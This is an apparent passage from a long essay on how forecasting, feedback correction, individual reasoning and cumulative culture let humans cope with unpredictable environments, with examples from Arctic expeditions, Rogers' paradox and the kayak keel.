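Economists have studied the same question in settings without chaos. In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2021) asked how much long-range forecasts are worth to a planner who can keep adjusting the plan. They argue that people often confuse being uncertain about the distant future with needing to predict it.

In the model, the planner chooses a number in every period, such as how much a firm produces. The best choice depends on outside conditions, such as the price, and the planner's loss is half the squared distance from that best choice. Changing last period's choice adds ½α(change)² to the loss, where α sets the size of the penalty for adjusting. Because this penalty rises with the square of the change, one large change adds more to the loss than several small ones with the same total, so the planner has a reason to look ahead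 and move early. In every period, the planner receives new forecasts for all later periods.

Millner and Heyen's 2018 draft of *Prediction* derives the planner's best policy, which is a weighted average of the present choice and the choices based on forecasts for each later period. Each period's weight is a constant fraction of the one before. At α = 3, adjustment is so costly that the planner follows less than 10 percent of the variation in conditions. If the planner also values each period 5 percent less than the one before, the fraction is about 0.55. Conditions expected five periods ahead then get about a twentieth of the weight of present conditions, and those ten periods ahead about one four-hundredth.

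Millner and Heyen then let the planner divide an imaginary budget of forecasting accuracy among all lead times. The planner put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when adjustment costs were very high. A forecast made ten periods ahead is worth less than it seems because the planner will receive nine more forecasts of the same conditions before they occur. When Millner and Heyen ignored the fact that later forecasts can replace earlier ones, the result could reverse, with longer-range forecasts always worth more.

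A period in the model is the time between forecast updates, so ten periods could be ten days for weather or two and a half years for inflation. The result also depends on the assumptions that the planner can always change course and that a mistake of a given size does the same harm in every situation. Both assumptions favour adaptation. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, contrasts such planners with farmers. Farmers choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot swap it two months later if the weather turns bad, so they need a forecast that covers the season. The model also assumes that the planner cannot affect the outside world, which suits a household or a firm better than an actor large enough to change its surroundings.

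### How people managed without long forecasts

Early humans could not control the weather, so feedback control in the engineering sense was only part of how they succeeded. They combined it with other methods that reduced the need for forecasts.

Navigation at sea is the example closest to the engineer's version of control by correction. Between roughly 1,000 and 700 years ago, Polynesian sailors settled Hawaii, Rapa Nui and New Zealand in canoes, without instruments. No navigator could have worked out the whole course in advance, because winds and currents kept pushing the canoe off it. Navigators steered by the stars and the swell and corrected their course as they went. Near the end of a voyage they could watch for birds such as terns, which fish at sea by day and return to land at dusk. By turning to follow the birds, a crew could reach an island that a course fixed in advance might have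 missed.

A second method is to avoid situations where prediction fails, as professional pinball players do. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes how they catch the ball with a flipper, hold it, and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely reaches the discs where its path becomes chaotic. Merchants in the Indian Ocean did something similar for many centuries. The monsoon winds reverse with the seasons, so traders sailed out on one wind and home on the other, and kept their ships in port when the sea was roughest. They needed to know the climate, which is regular, but didn't need to predict the daily weather.

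Heninger draws the opposite lesson from pinball, that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan to do consistently well. Gwern calls this a non sequitur. The calculation describes a ball that nobody is touching, so it doesn't establish what players can do, and Heninger acknowledges that good players avoid the chaotic part of the board. Gwern adds that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired. If so, chaos does little to limit their scores.

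Gwern is right about the game people actually play, but Heninger's calculation does set a ceiling in the game it describes, where the player tries to keep the ball among the three discs for as long as possible and has no influence after the launch. Outside pinball, control depends on how often people can act between one disturbance and the next, and neither of them measures that. Avoiding the chaos also has limits. Heninger notes that some ramps release extra balls after a few uses and guesses that designers added this feature to bring the chaos back.

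People can also prepare for every likely outcome instead of predicting which will happen. On the northern Eurasian steppe, tailored clothes and solid shelters protected people whenever the cold arrived. Stored food protects against bad harvests in the same way. The Inca state kept maize and freeze-dried potatoes in thousands of storehouses, many on cool, breezy hillsides. Its officials only needed to know that the crops would fail in some year, not which one. Such reserves take work and resources in every good year, and they run out if the bad years last too long.

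Irrigation goes further by changing the surroundings. Around 256 BC, engineers under the governor Li Bing divided the Min River in Sichuan at what is now Dujiangyan. When the river is low, most of the water flows into the channel that feeds the fields, but during a flood most of it flows down the other channel. The works respond to the river's level without any forecast of it, and they still water the Chengdu plain. Gwern applies the same idea to hurricanes. A government that cannot predict or steer a storm can change its tax and insurance rules decades earlier, so that fewer people build houses on the coast.

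Finally, people kept what worked. About 9,000 years ago, farmers in what is now southern Mexico began to grow teosinte, a wild grass with a few hard kernels on each ear. They saved seed from the plants they liked best, and over thousands of years teosinte became maize. The first farmers could not have foreseen a modern cob, but they didn't need to, because each season they only had to compare the plants in the field. This method works only if next year resembles this one closely enough for the same plants to do well, and if people pass their seed and knowledge on to later generations.

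The predictions these methods use are mostly easy to make. The sailor predicts the next few hours, the merchant the season, and the storekeeper only that bad years occur. In most of these cases, people left the chaotic system alone and made themselves less dependent on it.

### Where correction fails

A controller has to keep correcting, because even years of successful control leave no lasting benefit once correction ends. In the pinball example, a ball that is 5 mm off course when the pushes stop will be 2.5 cm off at the next bounce, more than the radius of a disc. Dujiangyan has lasted partly because people regularly clear the silt from its channels. On the Yellow River, levees held back ordinary floods for centuries while silt raised the river bed above the surrounding plain. Suppressing the small floods made the large one worse when the levees broke in 1887, and by most estimates it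 killed hundreds of thousands of people.

Correction can also come too slowly. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) dealt with systems that run as fast as the controller or faster, so that the system has changed by the time the controller has measured it and worked out a push. They calculated each push one or more cycles before applying it. This works in simulation, but it requires forecasting again, and every extra cycle of delay multiplies the error the controller must tolerate.

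AI Impacts considers an outsider trying to control a human brain, where the obstacles are speed and access. It argues that if chaos in the brain amplifies disturbances as small as single atoms, the correcting signal would have to be atom-sized and inside the brain, which would make people uncontrollable as well as unpredictable. The pinball example suggests that this requirement is too strict, since a controller can wait until an error is large enough to see and then correct it with a large push. But the controller would have to measure the brain's state and act on it within the fraction of a second before the error spreads, and an outsider who can only talk to someone does neither. AI Impacts adds that if activity at some intermediate scale is not chaotic, it would average out the atomic noise. The important disturbances would then come from the person's surroundings, which an outsider might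 be able to control.

Even a good controller sometimes fails. When Ott and colleagues added random noise to their example, the system stayed near the chosen cycle for long stretches but occasionally burst away, and the controller had to wait for it to return. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that, for many noisy channels, no controller can make the probability of large errors fall faster than a power law. Under a power law, very large errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

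A burst in a laboratory sets the work back a few minutes. Elsewhere it may be fatal, leaving no chance to correct it. Millner and Heyen's model leaves this out, because its planner survives every mistake and chooses again in the next period. Human history contains many fatal mistakes, such as canoes that missed their island and groups that ran out of food before spring. The species survived them because people lived in many separate groups, and when one was lost, the others could still try something else. Much of the correction in human history therefore happened across groups and did not help those that failed. A planner with only one attempt cannot learn that way.

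## The view that individual reasoning gave humans their advantage

Trial and error is slow, and some errors are fatal. Someone who can work out beforehand that a plan will fail can avoid trying it. Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution Through Strategic Modeling*, proposed that this kind of causal reasoning is the core of the difference between humans and other animals. They called the way of life it makes possible the cognitive niche, a niche being a species' role in its ecosystem.

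### Attacks that outpace genetic evolution

The hypothesis starts from the fact that nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism. Most organisms do better if nothing eats them, so natural selection gives them defences such as speed, armour and poison. Fruit is the main exception, because many plants benefit when an animal carries off their seeds. Attackers evolve ways around the defences, and the defences then improve. Neither side gets far ahead, because both change at the pace of genetic evolution.

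Humans upset this balance because they can devise a new attack within a lifetime, while the target's inherited defences stay the same. They can also combine steps that are useless separately. A pit catches little until someone covers it and drives animals towards it, but a person can plan all three steps at once. Genetic evolution cannot combine steps this way, because each intermediate change has to benefit the attacker. Tooby and DeVore list foods that people gained as a result, including nuts, bone marrow, burrowing animals, and plants that are poisonous until someone processes or cooks them.

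Hunters can change a trap from one day to the next, but a simple model from population genetics shows that prey can take centuries or longer to evolve wariness of it. Suppose that one animal in a thousand carries a gene that makes it wary of covered pits, and that carriers leave 10 percent more offspring than non-carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. For the gene to spread to 999 animals in a thousand, the ratio must grow about a millionfold, which takes ln(10⁶)/ln(1.1), or about 145 generations. For a large animal with four years between generations, that is 580 years. If the gene gives an advantage of only 1 percent, it takes more than 5,000 years.

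The advantage is much smaller against species that breed quickly. An insect with ten generations a year would complete the same change in under 15 years. Some animals also learn to defend themselves within their own lifetimes. Cosmides and Tooby mention in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002) that rats test unfamiliar foods so carefully that they routinely outwit exterminators.

Tooby and DeVore use the difference in speed to explain the surge of extinctions when humans entered new habitats. But even perfecting a hunting method over ten human generations would be much faster than genetic change in large prey. The extinctions therefore suggest that human methods improved faster than animal defences could evolve, but they fit slow improvement of techniques passed down as well as they fit individual reasoning.

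### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

Cosmides and Tooby distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Dedicated intelligence is the ability to solve a fixed set of problems that a species has faced throughout its evolution. A desert ant uses it to return home in a straight line after wandering in search of food over ground with few landmarks. Improvisational intelligence is the ability to solve new problems using conditions that may be true only in one place or for a limited time. They think humans have both, and that a very large share of human thought depends on the dedicated kind.

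Dedicated intelligence works very well under familiar conditions but can fail under new ones. Human colour vision corrects for changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset. It cannot correct for the light from the sodium lamps in some car parks, because human ancestors never encountered such light. Under those lamps, red, green and blue cars all look a muddy brown.

As an example of improvisation, Cosmides and Tooby compare a grazing bison with a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa. The bison chooses its food with inherited skills that work much the same way wherever bison live. The hunter tips arrows with poison from a local beetle species that is toxic only as a larva. Natural selection could not have built this knowledge into human brains, because it can only build in what holds across most of a species' range for many generations. Reasoning lets people also use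 facts that hold only in one place or for a short time.

Under this hypothesis, people can cope with unpredictability by discovering useful facts as conditions change, without knowing years ahead what the conditions will be. They do need to keep checking, because a fact that holds in one place can be dangerous to rely on in another. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of mushrooms that are edible in one place but poisonous three miles away. Likewise, a hunter who uses poison has to find out how long it stays strong and whether it kills buffalo as well as gazelle.

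Reasoning also makes trial and error far more efficient. Tooby and DeVore regard feedback as essential but insufficient, because the overwhelming majority of possible action sequences do harm. Suppose a task has six steps, with ten options at each. Trying all million possible sequences, at one a day, would take more than 2,700 years. If a rough grasp of cause and effect leaves only two options at each step, there are 64 sequences to try, which takes about two months.

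The grasp can be quite rough. Pinker notes in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010) that people's untaught ideas about motion resemble medieval physics more than Newton's. Hunters can manage with such ideas because they see where a spear lands and can adjust the next throw. In the pinball example, the player who misjudged how fast errors grow kept the ball near its path for the same reason.

People can also run some of their trials in imagination. Cosmides and Tooby describe someone who pictures a knife left near the edge of a counter, foresees a toddler reaching for it, and learns of the danger without an accident. This partly solves the problem that people can't learn from mistakes that kill them. But it only helps if the imagined scene resembles what would really happen, and a person who has never seen thin sea ice may not imagine falling through it.

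Cosmides and Tooby suspect that nobody can yet fully explain how improvisational intelligence evolved. They tentatively propose that people understand a new situation as a new combination of familiar elements. If so, people should struggle to improvise when the elements themselves are unfamiliar, and Cosmides and Tooby say this seems to be the case. They add that improvisation requires a lot of information about the situation at hand, which is a large concession because people get much of their information from one another.

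### An armadillo hunt

Pinker's best example comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who described how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The animals live several feet underground, in burrows that can run for many yards and have several entrances. Hunters recognise an active burrow by a cloud of insects that gathers nowhere else. At the entrance they light crusty material from an old termite nest, which burns slowly with heavy smoke, and fan the smoke inside. Smoke rising elsewhere reveals the other entrances, which they seal with dirt. Then they listen with their ears to the ground and dig where they hear the armadillo.

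On one armadillo hunt, the hunters dug several holes and found nothing. One man tore down a large vine, tied a knot in the end and pushed it into the burrow as far as it would go, twirling it so that the knot made a noise. The others heard it through the ground and marked the place. He then broke the vine off at the entrance, pulled it out and laid it on the ground along the line of the burrow, as a second guide to where to dig. They reached the armadillo on the next attempt. The smoke had already suffocated it, which may be why listening for its movements had failed.

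The hunters did not need to predict far ahead. They had blocked the armadillo's exits, so they did not have to predict where it would run. Each dig tested a guess within minutes or hours, and a wrong guess wasted only labour. When the usual method stopped working, they used their understanding of sound and distance to find another.

Tracking involves similar reasoning. In *The Art of Tracking*, Liebenberg (1990) writes that trackers cannot read everything from the marks in the sand, so they imagine themselves in the animal's position and form a hypothesis about what it was doing. If they can also use the hypothesis to predict where the next print will be, they soon find out whether it was right.

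The armadillo hunt is weaker evidence about where the know-how came from. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of it from earlier generations and improvised the rest. The use of insects and termite fuel looks like inherited knowledge, which may have taken many hunts to acquire. The vine looks like an improvisation, but the man may have seen someone use one before. At most, the story shows one person adding a clever step to a method that others had worked out.

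### Language and cooperation

In Pinker's account, people also learn from one another. He points out in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche* that a person can teach someone else to fish without losing the skill, whereas giving away a fish means no longer having it. Language makes such teaching easy and lets people learn from others' failures.

Suppose discovering how to catch a certain fish takes 100 days of failed attempts, while learning it from someone else takes one day. Fifty people working separately would spend 5,000 days. If one person makes the discovery and teaches the other 49, the group spends 149 days, or about three per person. A discovery that would hardly be worth the effort for one person alone can therefore be well worth it for a group.

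The discoverer still puts in most of the effort, and the pupils may overfish the lake. Pinker answers that people mostly share knowledge with relatives, or with others who are likely to return the favour. Teaching takes the teacher little effort and may help the pupil a lot, so both can gain from an exchange of favours. Boyd and colleagues object that if copying merely saves people the effort of learning for themselves, it does not make a population better adapted.

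Pinker thinks that intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together because an improvement in any one made the other two more useful. People with useful knowledge have something to trade, and language lets them trade it, along with promises of future help. Language depends on cooperation because people don't benefit from sharing knowledge with enemies.

This also helps explain why such a useful ability is so rare. Large brains consume a lot of energy and make birth more dangerous, so they evolve only where the benefits are unusually high. Human ancestors had grasping hands and walked upright before their brains expanded, so they could make and carry tools. They probably also lived in groups and ate some meat, which is nutritious but harder to obtain than leaves. Pinker acknowledges that humans are too unusual for anyone to test this account statistically across species.

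Other researchers doubt that the three always reinforce one another, or that intelligence came first. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025), in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, point out that living in a group can also reduce uncertainty, and therefore the need for intelligence. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that advanced human cognition evolved because it helped people pass on culture efficiently. On that account, individual reasoning is partly a product of culture, so human dominance is weaker evidence of what intelligence can achieve by itself.

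### What the hypothesis predicts

Some of Pinker's evidence fits both sides of the dispute. He cites data on hunter-gatherers showing that men produce less food than they eat until age 18. Their output peaks at 32, stays level until 45 and then declines slowly. Pinker infers that hunting depends on knowledge that takes a long childhood to acquire. This is plausible, but the figures do not show whether hunters worked out that knowledge themselves or learned it from their elders.

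He also predicts that geneticists will find many genes that natural selection favoured for their effects on intelligence, language or social behaviour. Such a discovery would count against a theory that explains human abilities by culture alone, but not against the view of Boyd and colleagues. They also think that natural selection shaped how people learn, and they accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee.

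The views differ more clearly in what they predict about people's understanding of their tools. If tools come from causal reasoning, the people who invent or improve them should understand why they work and pass that understanding on with the tool. Boyd and colleagues expect instead that people often use good designs without knowing why they work. Later researchers have tested this by asking people to improve simple devices.

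The other prediction is that capable people should be able to improvise a living in an unfamiliar habitat. Boyd and colleagues consider a strong form of it, asking whether a clever newcomer stranded in the Arctic could work out alone how to survive. They cite European explorers who died where local people flourished. Cosmides and Tooby are committed only to a weaker form, because they say that improvisation needs familiar elements and plenty of information. A fairer test would give a group of newcomers materials and animals somewhat like those at home, and enough time to recover from their first mistakes.

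That qualification is limited, however. If newcomers nearly always need more information than they could discover before they starve or freeze, then their survival depends mostly on inherited knowledge, even though they still need intelligence to use it.

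## The view that accumulated culture gave humans their advantage

Boyd and colleagues think that newcomers to a habitat nearly always need more information than they could discover in time. They accept that people are probably smarter than other animals but argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one of the habitats people occupy. They hypothesize that humans succeed through cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and tools that people have improved over generations until no individual could have invented them alone.

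Proponents of this view support it by comparing species. Chimpanzees can solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far cleverer than opossums, yet none of them lives in nearly as many habitats as humans do. Humans differ from other apes much more sharply in how well they learn from one another. The comparison isn't conclusive, since intelligence might make little difference to a species' range until it passes some threshold that only humans have reached.

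### What people need to know in the Arctic

Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Central Inuit there lived more simply than the Inuit of coastal Alaska or Greenland, but their equipment still took a great deal of knowledge to make.

They made winter clothes from caribou skins, which insulate better than seal or bear fur because the hairs are full of air. The best skins came from animals killed in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. Women scraped, moistened and stretched the hides until they were pliable, then sewed them into a bell-shaped parka that trapped heat but let moisture out when the wearer threw back the hood. They sewed boots with a waterproof double stitch, using needles so fine that the holes were narrower than the sinew thread.

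In winter they lived on the sea ice in snow houses about 3 m high, with a long entrance tunnel below the main room to keep the heat in. Skins hanging inside the walls kept the snow near freezing while the room reached 10 to 20 °C. They had no wood to burn, so they carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat on a wick of moss.

A team of hunters caught seals by watching the breathing holes that the animals keep open in the ice. They chose snow-covered ice, because otherwise the seals would hear their footsteps. Each hunter opened a hole, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler. The hunter then covered most of the hole again, tethered a bit of down over the gap and waited motionless, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, the hunter struck with a harpoon whose head came off in the seal but stayed tied to a line.

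Caribou hunting required a powerful bow, and the only wood available was driftwood, mainly spruce, which is too weak for a long bow. A short bow bends more sharply and breaks more easily. The Inuit made theirs thin from front to back and wide near the centre, with tips that curved away from the archer. When an archer draws a bow, the side facing the target stretches, and wood is weaker when stretched than when compressed. The Inuit therefore lashed a web of sinew along that side. Bow makers in central Asia glued the sinew on, but glue would probably have failed in the damp cold.

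A newcomer needs nearly all of this equipment at once. Suppose survival requires ten separate skills, and a clever newcomer has an 80 percent chance of working out each one in time. The chance of working out all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Someone who learns the skills from a neighbour avoids most of that risk.

### Franklin's crew and Amundsen's

In 1845, the British naval officer Sir John Franklin set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage, a sea route around the north of America. According to *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, ice trapped the ships on 12 September 1846 and carried them slowly towards King William Island, and 24 of the 129 men had died by 22 April 1848. The other 105 left the ships and headed south on foot, but none survived. Yet the island's main harbour has a name that means "lots of fat", and the Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived around the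 island for centuries.

In 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same harbour with six companions and stayed for two winters. He went looking for the Netsilik, who taught his party to sew clothes from skins, drive dog teams and catch seals. The party survived and went on to complete the first voyage through the passage. Boyd and colleagues treat the contrast as a natural experiment. Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to use that intelligence, but they starved because they lacked local knowledge.

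The two parties differed in other ways. Franklin's men were sick, numerous and short of time. They spent 19 months of the supposed two years on ships in drifting pack ice. In *Use your best endeavours to discover a sheltered and safe harbour*, Park and Stenton (2019) compared the expedition with others of the period, some of which stayed in the Arctic considerably longer but lost men only at about the Royal Navy's normal rate. They conclude that wintering in the pack ice was the ultimate cause of the disaster. An article in the CMOS Bulletin explains that ships normally wintered close to shore, as Franklin had been ordered to do. In the pack his crews could not hunt or fish, so they relied on stored food and became malnourished. At least 24 of the 105 who left the ships were so ill that they died within little more than 100 km. Even healthy and skilled hunters would have struggled to feed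 so many people arriving together.

No one knows what the men tried, either. Cavell (2009), in *Going native in the north*, points out that no detailed records of the expedition have turned up. Cavell found that most British periodical writers of the early 1850s assumed Franklin's men had adopted the Inuit way of life to survive, and saw nothing shameful in it. Their assumption was the opposite of a common story, that the crew refused to use Inuit methods out of prejudice.

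But the crew's sickness was partly related to their lack of knowledge. *DNA reveals 4 lost men from the doomed Franklin polar expedition* (Blakemore, 2026) reports that lead poisoning was once a popular explanation, but that researchers no longer think it played a major role. Scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C, is a more likely cause of at least some of the deaths. *Skeletons in the permafrost* reports signs of scurvy in 18 of 19 European whalers buried on Svalbard, who had lived largely on preserved food. Inuit hunters did not know about vitamin C, but they got it from fresh meat, much of it raw.

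The expeditions that wintered safely do not show that intelligence is enough either. Their crews relied on ships, guns, preserved food and a routine for choosing harbours that Europeans had developed over generations. Franklin's men lost much of the benefit of that inheritance in the pack ice, and Boyd says in *Culture*, a short essay for the Leakey Foundation, that two years was not enough time to acquire the knowledge they needed. This is a weaker claim than saying that newcomers could never acquire it. A healthy group of twenty with ten years to experiment might have done much better.

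Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes an 1854 expedition in which Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 experienced American frontiersmen into the forest of Darien, in Panama, ignoring advice from the local Cuna people. When their fishhook broke, the men could not make another that worked, nor could they make usable spears, fish traps or canoes. They poisoned themselves with unfamiliar plants and animals, including a toad. After the party split up, they tried to signal to each other with gunshots, but the forest muffled the high-pitched sound. The Cuna used drums, because low notes carry further among trees. Six men died, and a British survey team with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

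Strain's party had only about two months, and 21 of its 27 members survived, mostly by eating palm nuts. The cases may also be unrepresentative, since disasters make better stories than uneventful successes. Alexander Selkirk, a Scottish sailor, lived alone on a Pacific island from 1704 to 1709, although he had a musket, a mild climate and goats that earlier sailors had left behind. Given these cases, it is very unlikely that a few people could reinvent a whole local way of life within a year or two. The cases don't show what people could do with more time, but small isolated groups that lost useful tools and failed to reinvent them provide evidence over a longer period.

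### Methods that work without an explanation

People can benefit from a custom without knowing why it works, which suggests that tools and customs do not come mainly from individual reasoning. Henrich gives an example from the Americas, where cooks traditionally mix wood ash into maize. The ash is alkaline and releases niacin, a vitamin that the body cannot otherwise extract from the grain. Without enough niacin, people who live mainly on maize develop pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. Cooks told researchers that adding ash was just their custom and wasn't necessary. Europeans later adopted maize without the alkaline treatment, and pellagra became common among the poor who lived on it.

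Boyd and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Fiji, where taboos forbid pregnant and nursing women to eat certain sea creatures. Many of these contain toxins, and the taboos reduce fish poisoning. The women share the taboos but give quite different reasons for them. They mostly learn the taboos from women of high standing, who pass on little information beyond the rules themselves.

These examples show that useful practices can spread among people who don't understand them, but they may not be typical. People probably understand their bows better than their recipes, because an archer sees at once whether an arrow falls short, while a cook cannot see niacin. In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich say it is still unknown how well people understand the technologies they depend on. Field reports can't easily settle the question, so researchers have turned to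 laboratory tests.

### Why copying by itself is not enough

Pinker argued that social learning is beneficial because one person's discovery can save many others the effort. That is correct for a single discovery that stays useful. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers examined how the habit of copying evolves in a changing environment. He found that copying could spread through a population without making it any better off, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

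Suppose a population contains learners and copiers. Learners always find the best behaviour by themselves. That behaviour is worth 1, but learning it takes away 0.2, so each learner ends up with 0.8. Copiers avoid this loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. The environment changes between generations with probability 0.1, and each change makes every older behaviour worthless.

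Let p be the share of copiers and q the chance, averaged over many generations, that a copier has the right behaviour. A copier succeeds only if the environment has stayed the same, which has a probability of 0.9, and the person they copied was right. That person was a learner with probability 1 − p, and so certainly right, or another copier with probability p, and so right with probability q. Therefore

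q = 0.9[(1 − p) + pq]

Solving this for different shares of copiers gives the following payoffs:

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 56% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0 | n/a | 0 |

The first copiers do better than the learners, so they leave more offspring and copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers more often copy other copiers, and the environment is more likely to have changed since someone learned the information directly. Copying stops spreading at about 56 percent of the population, where both types get 0.8, the same as everyone got before copying existed. A population with 25 percent copiers would be slightly better off, but copying would keep spreading because each individual still gains by it.

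The average has to return to 0.8 because a learner's payoff is the same however many copiers there are, and at equilibrium copiers must do as well as learners. *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (2020) identifies this as the source of the paradox. A simulation in *The forces at hand* (2026) shows the same conflict between individual and population in a different model. Within a population, individuals who relied more on social learning tended to be fitter. But because nobody in a population of pure copiers produced new information, its average fitness was 16.8, compared with 19.8 for a population with no copying.

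*Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, a 2024 review, attributes Rogers' paradox to oversimplified models in which each individual either always learns independently or always copies. Real people do both, and they choose whom to copy. The paradox still shows that saving effort cannot by itself explain human success. To make a population better adapted, social learning must also help it produce better information.

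### How culture can produce better information

Social learning lets people be selective about when they learn for themselves. A hunter may notice how the colour and texture of ice relate to its strength on windy days after a thaw. Most hunters never get such a clear observation, and copying is safer for them. Boyd and colleagues have shown in models that this selective copying can spread and raise average fitness.

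A small change to Rogers' example shows how. Suppose that half the time a person has clear evidence, and learning reduces the payoff by 0.05, while the other half the evidence is poor, and learning reduces it by 0.35. The average reduction is still 0.2, so a population that always learns still gets 0.8. If everyone instead learns when the evidence is clear and copies when it is poor, copying succeeds 82 percent of the time and the average payoff rises to 0.88. Nobody gains by switching, because copying yields 0.82 on average, compared with 0.95 for learning from clear evidence and 0.65 for learning from poor evidence.

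Culture also lets small improvements accumulate. Small changes to a design are more likely to help than large ones, for a reason the geneticist Ronald Fisher worked out in 1930 for genetic changes. A bow has a length, width, cross section, taper and degree of recurve, so each possible bow can be represented as a point in a five-dimensional space. Suppose one point is the best design, and bows get worse with distance from it. Someone who alters a bow without understanding it moves in a random direction. A very small move brings the bow closer to the best design about half the time. A large move can overshoot, so it helps only if it points almost straight at the best design.

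If the present bow is at distance d from the best one and the change has size r, the change helps only when the cosine of the angle between its direction and the direction of the best design is greater than r/2d. The chance of that falls quickly as the change gets larger or the design gets more complicated:

| Size of change, compared with distance to the best design | Chance of improvement with 5 features | Chance of improvement with 20 features |
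|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 46% | 41% |
| One half | 32% | 14% |
| Equal | 16% | 1% |
| Double or more | 0 | 0 |

Each small change to a tool improves it very little, so one person tinkering for a lifetime would not get far. An animal that cannot copy others loses its improvements when it dies, and its young start again from whatever their genes provide. People can copy the best bow they have seen and then improve it. If each generation makes a tool 2 percent better, it will be 2.7 times as good after 50 generations, or about 1,250 years.

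Fisher's picture has only one best design, with a smooth slope leading to it. In practice, a good design may lie beyond several worse ones, and small steps alone will not reach it. The stern rudder, for example, came from one big recombination followed by many small adjustments. Boyd and colleagues describe how large European ships once steered with giant oars on their sides, one of which weighed 11,000 kg. Baltic shipwrights replaced these with a rudder hinged to the stern, probably by combining a Norse design with the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors. At first the new rudder made large Mediterranean ships hard to handle, because it sat in the turbulent water behind a blunt hull. Builders spent the next few centuries reshaping the stern and adding masts until it worked well.

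The third benefit of culture comes from copying successful people. Suppose your uncle's bow shoots further than yours. It is thicker and less tapered, and its sinew is plaited differently. You copy all three features, although only the plait made the difference. Over time, this kind of copying spreads the better plait. Someone else may copy one hunter's bow and another hunter's plait, and end up with a better weapon than either hunter has without inventing anything.

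Copying the successful also helps explain why people innovate even though others can copy them. Henrich argues that learners defer to skilled people in exchange for the chance to watch them closely. This resembles the trade in favours that Pinker describes, so the two sides agree on more than they appear to.

### The kayak keel

Boyd and colleagues give an example from West Greenland whose steps historians can follow. Inuit hunters used to paddle hard at a seal or whale and throw a harpoon straight over the bow. When guns arrived, the hunters could not use them from a kayak, because it veered off course before they could pick up the gun and aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind the kayak, which did not help. He then fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come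 loose.

Younger hunters copied him anyway, perhaps because he was successful and respected. Their plates were crude, so they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to keep the kayak straight enough for shooting. Over the next 50 years, hunters made small improvements until the plate became the modern kayak keel.

The key step was blind, since the young hunters moved the plate to avoid ridicule, not to steer better. But reasoning also helped people find plausible changes and recognise good ones. Reimer knew what problem he was trying to solve, tested two solutions and borrowed the second from a device that did a similar job. The young hunters then recognised that their accident was useful. Copying preserved the good changes for others to improve.

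In this respect, cultural accumulation resembles feedback control, except that the corrections pass from one person to the next. The hunters who perfected the modern keel could do so without Reimer having foreseen it and without knowing why his plate had failed. But the case is little evidence that one much more intelligent individual could do the same alone.

### How fast the environment changes

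Whether copying pays depends on how quickly old information goes out of date. In Rogers' model, if c is the cost of learning and u is the chance that the environment changes in a generation, copiers spread until their share reaches

(c − u) / [c(1 − u)]

With a learning cost of 0.2, the result is:

| Chance of change per generation | Share of copiers at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 79% |
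| 0.10 | 56% |
| 0.15 | 29% |
| 0.20 or more | 0 |

When change is likely enough, the previous generation is a poor guide and everyone does best to learn individually. The harder the problem, the more likely change must be before this is true. If the penalty for learning individually is 0.5 instead of 0.2, copying can be worthwhile until the chance of change reaches 0.5 per generation. Boyd and colleagues infer that people facing problems as hard as those in the Arctic should rely heavily on copying.

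When change is very rare, a species can adapt through its genes without the burden of a large brain. The gene for avoiding covered pits, in the example from the previous section, took 145 generations to spread. If conditions last 10,000 generations, a species that adapts at that speed is poorly adapted less than 2 percent of the time. If they last ten generations, it never adapts in time. Social learning is most useful between these extremes, when conditions change too fast for genes but slowly enough that parents still know something useful. Whether the past climate changed at such rates is a separate question.

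Culture can change faster than bodies do. Boyd and colleagues report a comparison by the archaeologist Charles Perreault, who gathered 573 cases of change in objects such as pots, stone points and houses, mostly from North America. The objects' dimensions changed about 50 times as fast per generation as those of jaws, teeth and thigh bones in the fossil record. But a pot may get wider because fashions shift, so the figure doesn't show that culture adapts people to their surroundings 50 times as fast.

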